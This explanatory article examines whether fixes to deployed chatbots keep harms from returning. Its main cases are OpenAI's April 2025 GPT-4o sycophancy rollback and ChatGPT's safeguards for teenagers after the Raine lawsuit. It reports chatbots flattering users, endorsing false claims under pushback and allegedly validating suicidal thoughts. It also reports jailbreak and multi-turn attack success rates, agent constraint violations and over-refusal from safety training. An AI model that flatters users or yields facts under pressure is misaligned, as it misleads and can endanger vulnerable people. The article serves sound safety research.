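# Do fixes to deployed chatbots stop harmful behavior from coming back?

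## What counts as a fix and what counts as recurrence

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people. The chatbots in wide use today run on large language models, which learn patterns from a large body of text and use them to produce replies. Companies keep changing these products after release, often to add features but sometimes to respond to harm. For example, a company may announce that it has dealt with a problem after its chatbot flattered a user into danger, coached a teenager in self-harm or produced abusive images. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), xAI (which makes Grok) and Character.AI (whose users talk with invented characters) have all made such announcements.

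A *fix* is any change that a company makes to a deployed chatbot to stop a harmful behavior, from adding one line of instructions to shutting the product down. *Recurrence* is the return of the behavior after a fix. A company can intervene at several points between the user's question and the chatbot's answer, and a behavior removed at one point can survive at another.

### Where a chatbot's behavior comes from

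The model itself is a large file of numbers, called weights, which the company sets in two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict text from books, websites and other writing, and picks up knowledge along with any ugly content in those sources. In the second, called post-training, the company trains the model on examples of good answers, or on people's ratings of its answers, until it replies helpfully, declines certain requests and keeps to a certain tone. The weights then usually stay the same until the company trains a new version.

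The company places a system prompt before the user's first message. This is a set of standing instructions that may run to several pages, and it can give the chatbot a name, a manner and a list of subjects to avoid. The model processes these instructions and the user's words as one stretch of text. Post-training rewarded the model for following such instructions, so it does most of the time.

Filters check the messages going into and out of the model. One filter can screen what the user sends, and another can screen the model's reply before the user sees it. Many filters are smaller models, called classifiers, that score a message for signs of something such as sexual content or suicidal intent and block it when the score passes a threshold. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes layers of checks at AI companies: fast classifiers that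 work during the conversation, slower ones that examine flagged exchanges later, and periodic reviews of the logs. Only the fast classifiers can stop an answer before the user reads it.

Account controls determine which version of the chatbot each user gets. They cover whether a user must log in, how old the company thinks the user is, whether a parent has linked an account, and how many messages the user can send in an hour.

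People can often use the same model through several *surfaces*, such as an app, a website, a social media account, or a programming interface that other companies use to build their own products. The weights may be identical on every surface while the system prompt, filters and account controls differ.

### The kinds of fix

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early paper that groups what a developer can do about a dangerous model in use into five categories: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its capabilities or features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. The paper focuses on catastrophes such as engineered pandemics. For the more everyday harms of consumer chatbots, seven kinds of fix matter most, and they vary widely in speed, whom they reach and how they fail.

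The quickest fix is a new system prompt. An employee edits the text, and every conversation that starts afterwards uses the new instructions, so the change can take effect within minutes of approval. The edit only affects products that use that prompt. Outside developers who access the model through the API mostly write their own prompts, so their customers don't get the fix. The model also follows the new instruction only as well as post-training has taught it to follow instructions in general. A user can argue against the instruction, its influence can fade over a long conversation, and a later edit can remove it as quickly as it was added.

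Further post-training changes the model itself. It typically takes days or weeks, since the company has to collect examples of the bad behavior, train a new version and test it. The change then applies in every product that switches to the new version. It is unclear how much of the bad behavior this removes. O'Brien and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to guide training, leads a model away from dangerous answers without deleting its ability to give them. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who go further and argue that the method may merely hide problem behavior. A model can therefore refuse harmful requests that resemble its new training examples but comply with one that does not. Training against one fault can also produce another, such as refusing harmless questions.

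A company can also add a filter instead of changing the model. A list of banned phrases takes hours to write, and a trained classifier takes longer. Either one protects only the traffic that the company routes through it, so an app may have a filter that the programming interface lacks. If the threshold for blocking is low, filters block people who want help with a crime novel or with their own grief, but raising it lets more harmful answers through, especially when users switch languages or write in code words. Automated monitors also miss some failures afterwards. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

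Restricting a feature means removing or limiting something the chatbot can do, such as editing photographs of real people. The change can take effect within hours. O'Brien and colleagues list two limits that affect long conversations: a cap on how much earlier text the model can process, and an automatic reset after a certain number of messages. Popchanovska and colleagues distinguish restrictions on the system itself from limits on who may use it, and in which places or circumstances. A company that blocks a dangerous feature in one country leaves it available everywhere else. Even a restriction that applies everywhere can fail if users find another feature that gives the same result.

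Age checks and alerts operate at the level of the account. An age check estimates or verifies how old a user is, and the company then gives minors a stricter version of the chatbot. An alert tells a parent or the company's staff that a conversation has become worrying. These systems can take weeks or months to build. Age checks work only for users they identify correctly, so a teenager who passes as an adult by giving a false birth date doesn't get the stricter version. Parental alerts reach only families that have linked their accounts. Alerts also go out after the exchange that triggered them, and the chatbot's answers stay the same unless the company changes something else.

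In a rollback, the company replaces a faulty version with an earlier one. Because the company still has the old weights, the switch may take no more than a day or so, and everyone using the faulty version gets the replacement. Whether this helps depends on how old the fault is. O'Brien and colleagues note that it may be unclear whether returning to a previous model would solve the problem, and that the developer may then have to withdraw earlier versions too. A rollback also doesn't change the training methods that produced the faulty version, and the company may well use them for the next model.

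The remaining fix is withdrawal, which should be the surest, but a company can accidentally turn a withdrawn chatbot back on. An early example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Tay built its replies partly from what people sent it, some of them sent it slurs, and the account was soon posting racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. Almost a week later, Tay came back and sent the same message to many of its followers, according to Reuters' *Microsoft chatbot returns to life, spews spam* (2016). Microsoft said Tay had been "inadvertently activated" during testing, while the company was still making adjustments, according to NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter*. Microsoft later retired Tay and released a successor, Zo, in December 2016.

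Tay was easy to withdraw. O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither Tay nor Galactica, a model that Meta withdrew after three days because it made things up, had been around long enough for other products to depend on it. They worry that companies will hesitate more once thousands of businesses have built on a model. Withdrawal also works only while the company controls access. If it has published the weights, anyone may have a copy, and O'Brien and colleagues consider restrictions on such models largely unenforceable.

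### Three kinds of recurrence

The simplest kind of recurrence is under the *same request*, when someone sends the same words on the same surface and gets the harmful answer again. Either the fix did not work, has lapsed, or never reached that surface. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so a request that draws a harmful answer one time in twenty will look fixed to most people who try it once. The useful measure is therefore a harmful-response rate, the number of harmful answers divided by all answers in a stated test. A *retest* is such a test run after the fix.

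Recurrence can also mean that the same harm returns under *new wording or on another surface*. The user paraphrases, switches language, wraps the request in a story, moves from the app to the website, or keeps talking. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment on long conversations. The researchers pressed several models over many turns on two harmful subjects, specialized medical advice and weapon construction, and had a separate safety classifier judge each reply. Safe behavior in the first turn did not reliably predict later behavior. One suggested reason is that when a model only partly refuses, whatever it conceded stays in the conversation history, and the model may build on it. The experiment covered only two subjects, but it suggests that a company that retests with single questions could miss this kind of recurrence.

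The third possibility is that the harm returns in a *later version*. Companies replace their models often, and a correction to the old model's weights does not automatically carry over to the new model's. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 hostile prompts to two generations of models from four companies and had people rate the answers for harm. Harmful answers became more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5, but less common in the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often, which probably explains part of the rise. Seventeen annotators rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, so some of the change could be due to the raters.

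Results are similarly mixed for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only conversing. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Misbehavior fell in five families and rose in four, with the largest increases in Grok (22.8 percentage points) and GPT (14.9).

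Retesting with a fixed set of prompts can mislead, though. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search to generate many different attacks against each generation of Gemma, Google's family of freely downloadable models. The attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. Each model had only three runs, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size. Attacks that worked on one generation worked on another only 1.4 to 7.9% of the time. A company that retested Gemma 3 with only the prompts that had worked on Gemma 2 would therefore have seen a large improvement, even though a new search produced more successful attacks against Gemma 3. Overall rates can also mislead, since Gemma 4 gave almost no harmful answers about cybercrime but its rate for misinformation was still 52.8%.

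These comparisons show that safety in general can decline between versions, so a repaired fault could plausibly return. They give little evidence of how often that happens, because none of them tested whether a particular fix lasted.

All three kinds of recurrence depend on a judgment about what counts as the same harm. Tay's first failure was racist abuse and its second was spam, so the withdrawal had failed even though the abuse had not come back. Zo is harder to classify. A reporter later elicited a disparaging remark about the Quran from it, which could be a return of Tay's problem in a later product or an unrelated lapse on a much smaller scale. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, helps a little with its category of "incident variant", which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) defines as an event with similar causes, harms and system characteristics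 to an earlier one. But the definition doesn't mention fixes, so a variant may be the same fault harming a second person before any repair.

### Reach and adequacy

*Reach* is the share of affected products or users that a fix gets to. *Adequacy* is whether the fix removes the hazard where it is applied. People who write about recalls have long worried about reach, because a manufacturer of heaters or cribs must find each owner and persuade them to act. A chatbot company changes the software on its own servers, so nearly every user gets the new version at once, often without knowing it.

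A made-up example shows why the two need separate names. Suppose a company recalls 1,000 dangerous heaters, 400 owners respond, and the repair works every time. Suppose also that a chatbot gives 1,000 harmful answers a day, and that a fix reaches every user but prevents only 400 of those answers. If adequacy is the fraction of the hazard that the fix removes where it applies, and every unit or user carries the same risk, then

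remaining hazard = 1 − (reach × adequacy)

and the result is 60% in both cases. The heater company has a reach of 0.4 and an adequacy of 1; the chatbot company has the reverse. Their next steps are quite different. The heater company knows that 600 units are still out there and can write to the owners again. The chatbot company cannot say which conversations will go wrong tomorrow, and may not know that any will. The correction rate, the share of recalled units that the maker has repaired, replaced or refunded, is the usual yardstick for product recalls, and it would flatter almost any change on a server.

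When a company announces that it has rolled out a fix to all users, it is describing the fix's reach, not its adequacy. Even then, the fix may not reach everyone. API customers may still be using an older model, a fix for minors misses those the company takes for adults, and downloaded weights stay unchanged. For a change to the main app, however, reach is usually easy to achieve, while there is little evidence about adequacy.

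### What incident databases record

Researchers have used public collections of AI incidents to study how companies respond when something goes wrong. These collections draw mainly on news reports and cover many systems besides chatbots, including facial recognition and driver assistance.

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, studied 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run collection. They read through the entries and picked out 671 in which someone had done more than talk, for instance by issuing a refund or redesigning a product. From a random 200 of these, they built a list of ten kinds of response by hand. They then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to apply the list to the full set. On a sample of 200 incidents also labeled by human coders, the model identified the type of action correctly 87% of the time. Statements by the party responsible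 were by far the most common response, appearing in 541 incidents. Removal of content or recall of a product appeared in 121, a change to the system's design or development in 112, and discontinuation of a product or feature in 47, or about 4%. An accuracy of 87% is good enough for a category that covers half of all incidents, but a few dozen mistakes could greatly change the count of discontinuations.

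Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) report a far higher figure in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*. They studied 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, excluding scams, deliberate misuse and pure misinformation. They used software to search the reports for keywords that matched requirements in European law and in a voluntary American risk framework. By this method, 57.5% of the incidents involved some form of recall, suspension or removal, while only 9.4% showed evidence of continuous monitoring. Outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators had detected 95% of the incidents.

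The gap between 4% and 57.5% comes more from how the studies coded incidents than from what companies did. Xiao and colleagues counted the long-term or permanent end of a product, feature or dataset. Mumtaz and colleagues counted any wording about a recall, suspension or shutdown, which includes a pause of a few days and might include an article in which critics only called for such a step. Adding Xiao and colleagues' removals and recalls to their discontinuations gives at most 168 incidents, or 16%. Mumtaz and colleagues have not yet checked their keyword coding against expert judgment, so their 57.5% is best read as a rough upper figure. The 9.4% may instead be too low, because a company can monitor its product closely without any newspaper mentioning it.

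Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract countermeasures from 9,705 news articles in three incident collections. The model found countermeasures in 6,893 articles and assigned up to five labels to each of these. The researchers reviewed 300 of the classified texts by hand. Their categories are useful, and include one for companies that deny responsibility and change nothing. The counts are harder to use, because a scandal that fifty newspapers cover can be counted fifty times. Although the paper's title is about what works, the data only record what people did.

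Measuring a recurrence rate would require a list of fixes and a retest of each after a stated period. Public records seldom follow an incident that far. Xiao and colleagues warn that similar harms may recur after a removal and that discontinued features may reappear in modified form, but their data cannot show how often either happens. More technical catalogs have the same gap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of failures and demonstrated weaknesses in AI agents, with a field for whether the safeguards held, but that information was missing from the sources for 390 of them. Kumar and colleagues note that safeguards that work are "seldom reported" and say their counts cannot be used to estimate how well any safeguard performs.

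Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or several. Database editors who decide this differently will get different counts from the same events. Sidhu and colleagues also note that the European Commission's template for reporting serious incidents has a field for an end date but doesn't define it. One company could enter the day it changed the system, and another the day the harm stopped.

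## ChatGPT's flattery after the April 2025 rollback

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made the chatbot so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Evidence that ChatGPT became less sycophantic in general starts only with GPT-5, a new model released that August. Tests published in 2026 show that the tendency remains.

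### The update and its reversal

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's postmortem, reports five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in its first year. The update that made the model too flattering started reaching users on April 24, 2025, and had reached all of them by the next day.

Users complained right away. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. More worryingly, users reported that the chatbot praised and reassured them even after they said they had stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's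 *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had been validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the full rollback took about 24 hours.

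### How the reward changed

The last stage of OpenAI's post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of scores called reward signals rates them, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely in future. The signals cover things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Each has a weight, and in the simplest case the total is a weighted sum:

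total reward = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

For the April update, OpenAI added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A made-up example shows how this can lead to flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone would favor the frank answer. If the thumbs signal gets 40% of the weight, the frank answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training now favors flattery even though the main signal's scores haven't changed.

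OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The changes involved user feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It called this explanation an early assessment and was even less sure about the role of memory. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

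### Why the tests missed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which test the candidate model on fixed sets of prompts. It also runs safety evaluations, which can block a launch but at the time focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In-house experts talk with the model in what the company calls a "vibe check". In an A/B test, a small number of users get the new version, and OpenAI compares their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one.

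None of the evaluations that OpenAI used for launch decisions specifically tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Good offline scores were therefore little evidence that a model was not sycophantic. The A/B test was arguably worse than useless for detecting sycophancy, because it measured users' approval, which flattery wins. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the version known internally as HH to the other finalists and were more likely to come back to it daily.

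The expert testers came closest to catching the problem, though accounts differ on how close they came. OpenAI says that some of them felt the model was "slightly off" and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific warning before launch and released the model anyway.

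OpenAI concedes that launching the update was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over testers' informal "vibe checks". Testing for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

### What OpenAI promised

In its postmortem, OpenAI committed to changing how it releases models. It would formally approve each model's behavior before launch, and would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It would give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing in the final decision. It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, add sycophancy evaluations to the release process,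 and build better tests of whether a model follows the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. In some cases, users who opted in would try a version in an "alpha" phase before release. The company would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, had also promised changes to the product. The company would refine its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, add more guardrails for honesty, give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, and let people choose among several default personalities.

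Outsiders can check whether OpenAI has kept some of its promises, such as publishing release notes and sycophancy scores. The promise that would have mattered most in April was to let testers' misgivings stop a launch, and it is much harder for outsiders to find out whether that has happened since the rollback.

### What the rollback restored

OpenAI told users that they were back on "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". That version, called GG internally, dated from late March and had problems of its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote after the episode that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in math, science and coding that OpenAI wanted to keep.

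The complaints also started before HH. In March, Altman and other company leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. The Algorithmic Bridge, an AI newsletter, describes public warnings about growing sycophancy that built up over roughly ten days and then rose steeply after the late-April update. HH seems to have made an existing fault much more obvious. Restoring the previous version removed the increase but left the earlier sycophancy in place, a risk of rollbacks that O'Brien and colleagues had raised in 2023.

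It is hard to say how much the rollback helped, because the postmortem gives no sycophancy score for either version. Reporters did some informal retesting. After the rollback, a CNN (2025) journalist asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It offered a philosophical reading of the question, then said that no evidence supports the idea that any human is literally a deity. That answer is sensible, but the question was rather blatant, and one answer is little evidence of how ChatGPT behaves when someone spends three hours developing a theory of physics with it.

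GPT-4o remained the default until August. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, some of which led to the lawsuits covered in the next section. These cases don't show how much GG, HH or other things in people's lives contributed, but they give reason to doubt that the trouble ended on April 29.

### The drop with GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and this time it changed the training. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, then used the scores as a reward signal. This signal penalized flattery, which the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had encouraged.

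On a fixed set of messages chosen because they could draw out a bad response, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, where lower is better. GPT-5's fast model, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, and its slower reasoning model scored 0.040. In a random sample of responses from real traffic during early A/B tests, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% less prevalent with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less prevalent for paying users. If that measure is right, the fix had an adequacy of about 0.7, and between a quarter and a third of the sycophantic answers remained.

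The real-traffic figures are more valuable than the test results because they don't depend on OpenAI's choice of test messages. But the company called them preliminary and published only the relative change, so readers can't tell whether the 70% drop started from one sycophantic answer in five or one in a thousand. The average also doesn't show whether the most dangerous answers fell as much as mild compliments did. If OpenAI graded the finished model with a tool similar to the one that supplied the training reward, the model may have learned to avoid what that tool detects while flattering people in ways it misses.

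*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful outside audit so far. The researchers wrote 14 conversation openers involving conspiracy theories, symptoms of psychosis or mania, and pseudoscience. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user and continued each conversation for 20 turns. The researchers tested every opener on GPT-4o and GPT-5, both on the ChatGPT website and through the API, which made 56 conversations in all. Two research assistants graded each reply for four undesirable behaviors (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four desirable ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each behavior from 1 to 3.

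On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much undesirable behavior per turn as GPT-5, after weighting for strength. That supports OpenAI's claim of a large improvement, in the interface that most people use. The audit tested GPT-4o months after the rollback, so it is also further evidence that the rollback had left plenty to fix. However, desirable behavior rose only slightly. GPT-5 flattered and escalated less, but it was still sycophantic and rarely challenged the user.

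The audit's sample of fourteen openers was small, and its two graders agreed only moderately (their scores for overall desirable and undesirable behavior had a correlation of 0.52), although the main results held with either grader. The researchers ran the website tests in temporary chats so that one conversation could not affect the next. As a result, the audit did not test the memory feature, which OpenAI had suspected of making the flattery worse.

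OpenAI describes the versions of these models in its programming interface as a way to evaluate how ChatGPT behaves. Yet Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly in the interface as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better in the interface. A researcher who used only the interface, as most do, would therefore have found a much bigger improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 than ChatGPT's users got. Kirgis and colleagues also tested the same interface model twice, two months apart, and found that its behavior had completely reversed. A single good result may therefore not stay true for long, even if the model's name stays the same.

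### Still present in 2026

In November 2026 UNESCO and University College London published a test of how AI models handle climate science. The researchers examined up to 33 models and challenged 15 of them on answers they had got right, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and then with fabricated evidence. *AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that every model gave way, and that some even endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under this pressure.

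Of the answers that the models changed, about 80% changed at the first sign of disagreement, so the fabricated evidence was mostly unnecessary. Often the user only had to say "I don't think that's right." Ignorance is not a good explanation for these changes, because the best models had answered 88 to 96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly.

These figures combine models from many companies, so they cannot show whether ChatGPT improved. They also measure something different from the excessive praise HH was known for. A model could stop overpraising business plans and still abandon a correct fact when a user contradicts it. Both behaviors count as sycophancy, but training against one may not fix the other.

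*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares models by release date. All of them gave users more considerations for the user's position than against it, and on average all agreed with and flattered participants. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024 the trend has been slightly upward but not statistically significant (p = 0.136; if there were no real trend, one at least this strong would appear about 14% of the time). The study's standard chatbot was more sycophantic than 64.8% of the models compared. Its score averages results from GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.2, so it is impossible to tell how much of the sycophancy came from the older model.

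None of this contradicts the drop that OpenAI and Kirgis and colleagues measured between GPT-4o and GPT-5, because one company can improve one model even if the industry as a whole has not improved. But it does mean that the problem can't be called solved, and it leaves open whether the improvement has lasted in versions after GPT-5.

### How user approval brings the fault back

Those later versions are a concern because many people liked the old behavior. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then reversed the decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. VentureBeat reported that a substantial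 share of people also chose GPT-4o in blind comparisons, where they did not know which model had written which answer, so nostalgia for the name cannot fully explain the preference.

OpenAI was also under commercial pressure to make ChatGPT more appealing. In October 2025 Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and that ChatGPT could act like a friend again for those who wanted one.

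User approval can affect a model even if it isn't used in training. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, an online essay prompted by the GPT-4o affair, compares a company's release decisions to reinforcement learning. A company running A/B tests keeps the updates that do well on retention, however they were made, much as a training algorithm keeps the changes that improve a model's score. Over many releases, this selects for models that people return to, and some people may return for the flattery. The selection is weaker than in training because a company makes far fewer releases than a training run makes adjustments. But OpenAI picked HH from a handful of candidates this way, and that single round was enough to select a flattering model.

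Sycophancy also has sources other than user ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports measurements of sycophancy in several families of open models at successive stages of training. Even the base models, which had only learned to predict text, often gave up a correct answer under pressure. The tendency to echo a user's opinions grew during later training, but in two of the families, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, most of the growth came before the stage that uses preferences between answers. That stage made no difference to SmolLM3 and added 7.2 percentage points for Tülu 3. The results may not carry over to ChatGPT, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from real customers. Still, they suggest that removing a bad reward signal, which is roughly what the rollback did, leaves a model that is still sycophantic, so a company has to train against the tendency in each new model.

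OpenAI's countermeasures partly address this problem. The sycophancy score in GPT-5's training pushes directly against the pull of user ratings, and if the company really does block launches over behavior, it should not release a popular but flattering version. OpenAI also says it gives long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate reactions. It says people return to a product because it is useful, which is surely true of most of them. But retention data does not distinguish people who return for help with a spreadsheet from people who return for reassurance that they have discovered a new branch of mathematics.

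OpenAI has also tried to separate warmth from agreement. It says that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people pick a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Warmth and agreement seem hard to separate in practice, although a friendly chatbot can in principle still disagree with its user. A study led by Lujain Ibrahim of the Oxford Internet Institute found that warmer chatbots were 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to support users' false beliefs, according to the news report *Friendly AI Chatbots More Likely to Support Conspiracy Theories, Study Finds*. If the same is true of OpenAI's friendlier settings, some users who choose them may be bringing back part of the flattery, and a test of the default style would not detect it.

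OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some of them protested again, partly because they found its replacement cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 0.1% of that is 800,000 people. OpenAI also said in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that the model would remain available through the programming interface, where Kirgis and colleagues had found that it behaved worst.

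## ChatGPT's safeguards for teenagers and people in crisis

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had validated his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. In the year after the lawsuit, the company introduced parental controls, retrained ChatGPT's default model, began estimating users' ages and launched a version for teenagers. OpenAI reported that undesired responses in sensitive conversations fell by well over half. Outside testers still got harmful answers in late 2026 and found some of the new safeguards unreliable.

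### What OpenAI promised after the lawsuit

Adam's mother, Maria Raine, told NBC News that ChatGPT "doesn't do anything" even when it knows a user is suicidal and has a plan, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. A week after the lawsuit, OpenAI promised parental controls in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) and said it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

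OpenAI released the parental controls later in September. A parent who links their account to that of a teenager aged 13 to 17 can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off features such as voice and image generation, and get an alert if OpenAI's systems detect signs of a crisis. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but the parent is then notified.

ChatGPT switches models one message at a time, and the switch only helps if the system recognizes that the user is in distress. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system may temporarily switch models when a conversation turns to emotional subjects. OpenAI (2025) later chose GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, for many of these messages so that people in distress would get a quicker reply.

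On October 3, OpenAI also replaced the default model with a retrained version, after working with more than 170 clinicians. In January 2026 it said it would start placing suspected minors in an under-18 version automatically. A machine-learning model predicts each user's age from signals such as their stated age, the times of day they are active and the subjects they discuss. Adults wrongly placed in that version can verify their age through an outside service.

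ChatGPT for Teens followed on August 18, 2026. It uses the same model as ordinary ChatGPT, with settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that switch on for users known or suspected to be 13 to 17, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). One setting makes ChatGPT more cautious about sensitive content, and teenagers can't turn it off. OpenAI also promised alerts about eating disorders, reminders to take breaks, and a chatbot that would not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The eating-disorder alerts went live on September 10.

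### OpenAI's own measurements

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) that its retrained model gave 65 to 80% fewer undesired responses in conversations related to mental health. It judged responses against its own guides, written with advice from clinicians, which describe good and bad responses to users who show signs of psychosis or mania, talk about suicide or self-harm, or rely on the chatbot at the expense of their real relationships. Any response that did not fully comply with the guides counted as undesired, so the figure covers clumsy answers as well as dangerous ones.

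OpenAI published three sets of results:

| Subject | Fall in undesired responses, real conversations | Fall according to clinicians, hard test cases | Compliant responses according to automated graders, hard test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% (677 responses) | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 responses) | 77% before, 91% after |
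| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (507 responses) | 50% before, 97% after |

The 65 to 80% range comes from real conversations and is relative to the version of GPT-5 released on August 15. OpenAI gives no starting rate, as with its sycophancy figures, and doesn't explain how it graded these responses. It also had to find the conversations, which it says is difficult because they are so rare. If its detection system misses someone whose distress is subtle, the figures leave out that conversation, and the chatbot may well have missed the distress too.

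OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which was about 1.2 million people a week when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. If the 65% figure is right, the fix removed about 65% of the undesired responses in these conversations (an adequacy of about 0.65) and left roughly a third.

Clinicians found a smaller improvement. They compared the new model with GPT-4o instead of the August version of GPT-5, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the others. They graded responses to cases that OpenAI had chosen because those cases were likely to go wrong. The clinicians came from a network that OpenAI had assembled, and some members of that network also wrote ideal responses for the company. They agreed on whether a response was acceptable 71 to 77% of the time, so a result such as 39% could depend a lot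 on the graders' judgment.

The automated scores probably deserve the least weight, even though they look the most impressive. OpenAI says in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it built these tests around cases its existing models were handling badly. Testing on such cases is a sensible way to find room for improvement, but it exaggerates progress. Because a model's answers vary, even the old model would probably do better on a second try at prompts it had just failed. Some of the rise from 27% to 92% could therefore come from how OpenAI chose the cases.

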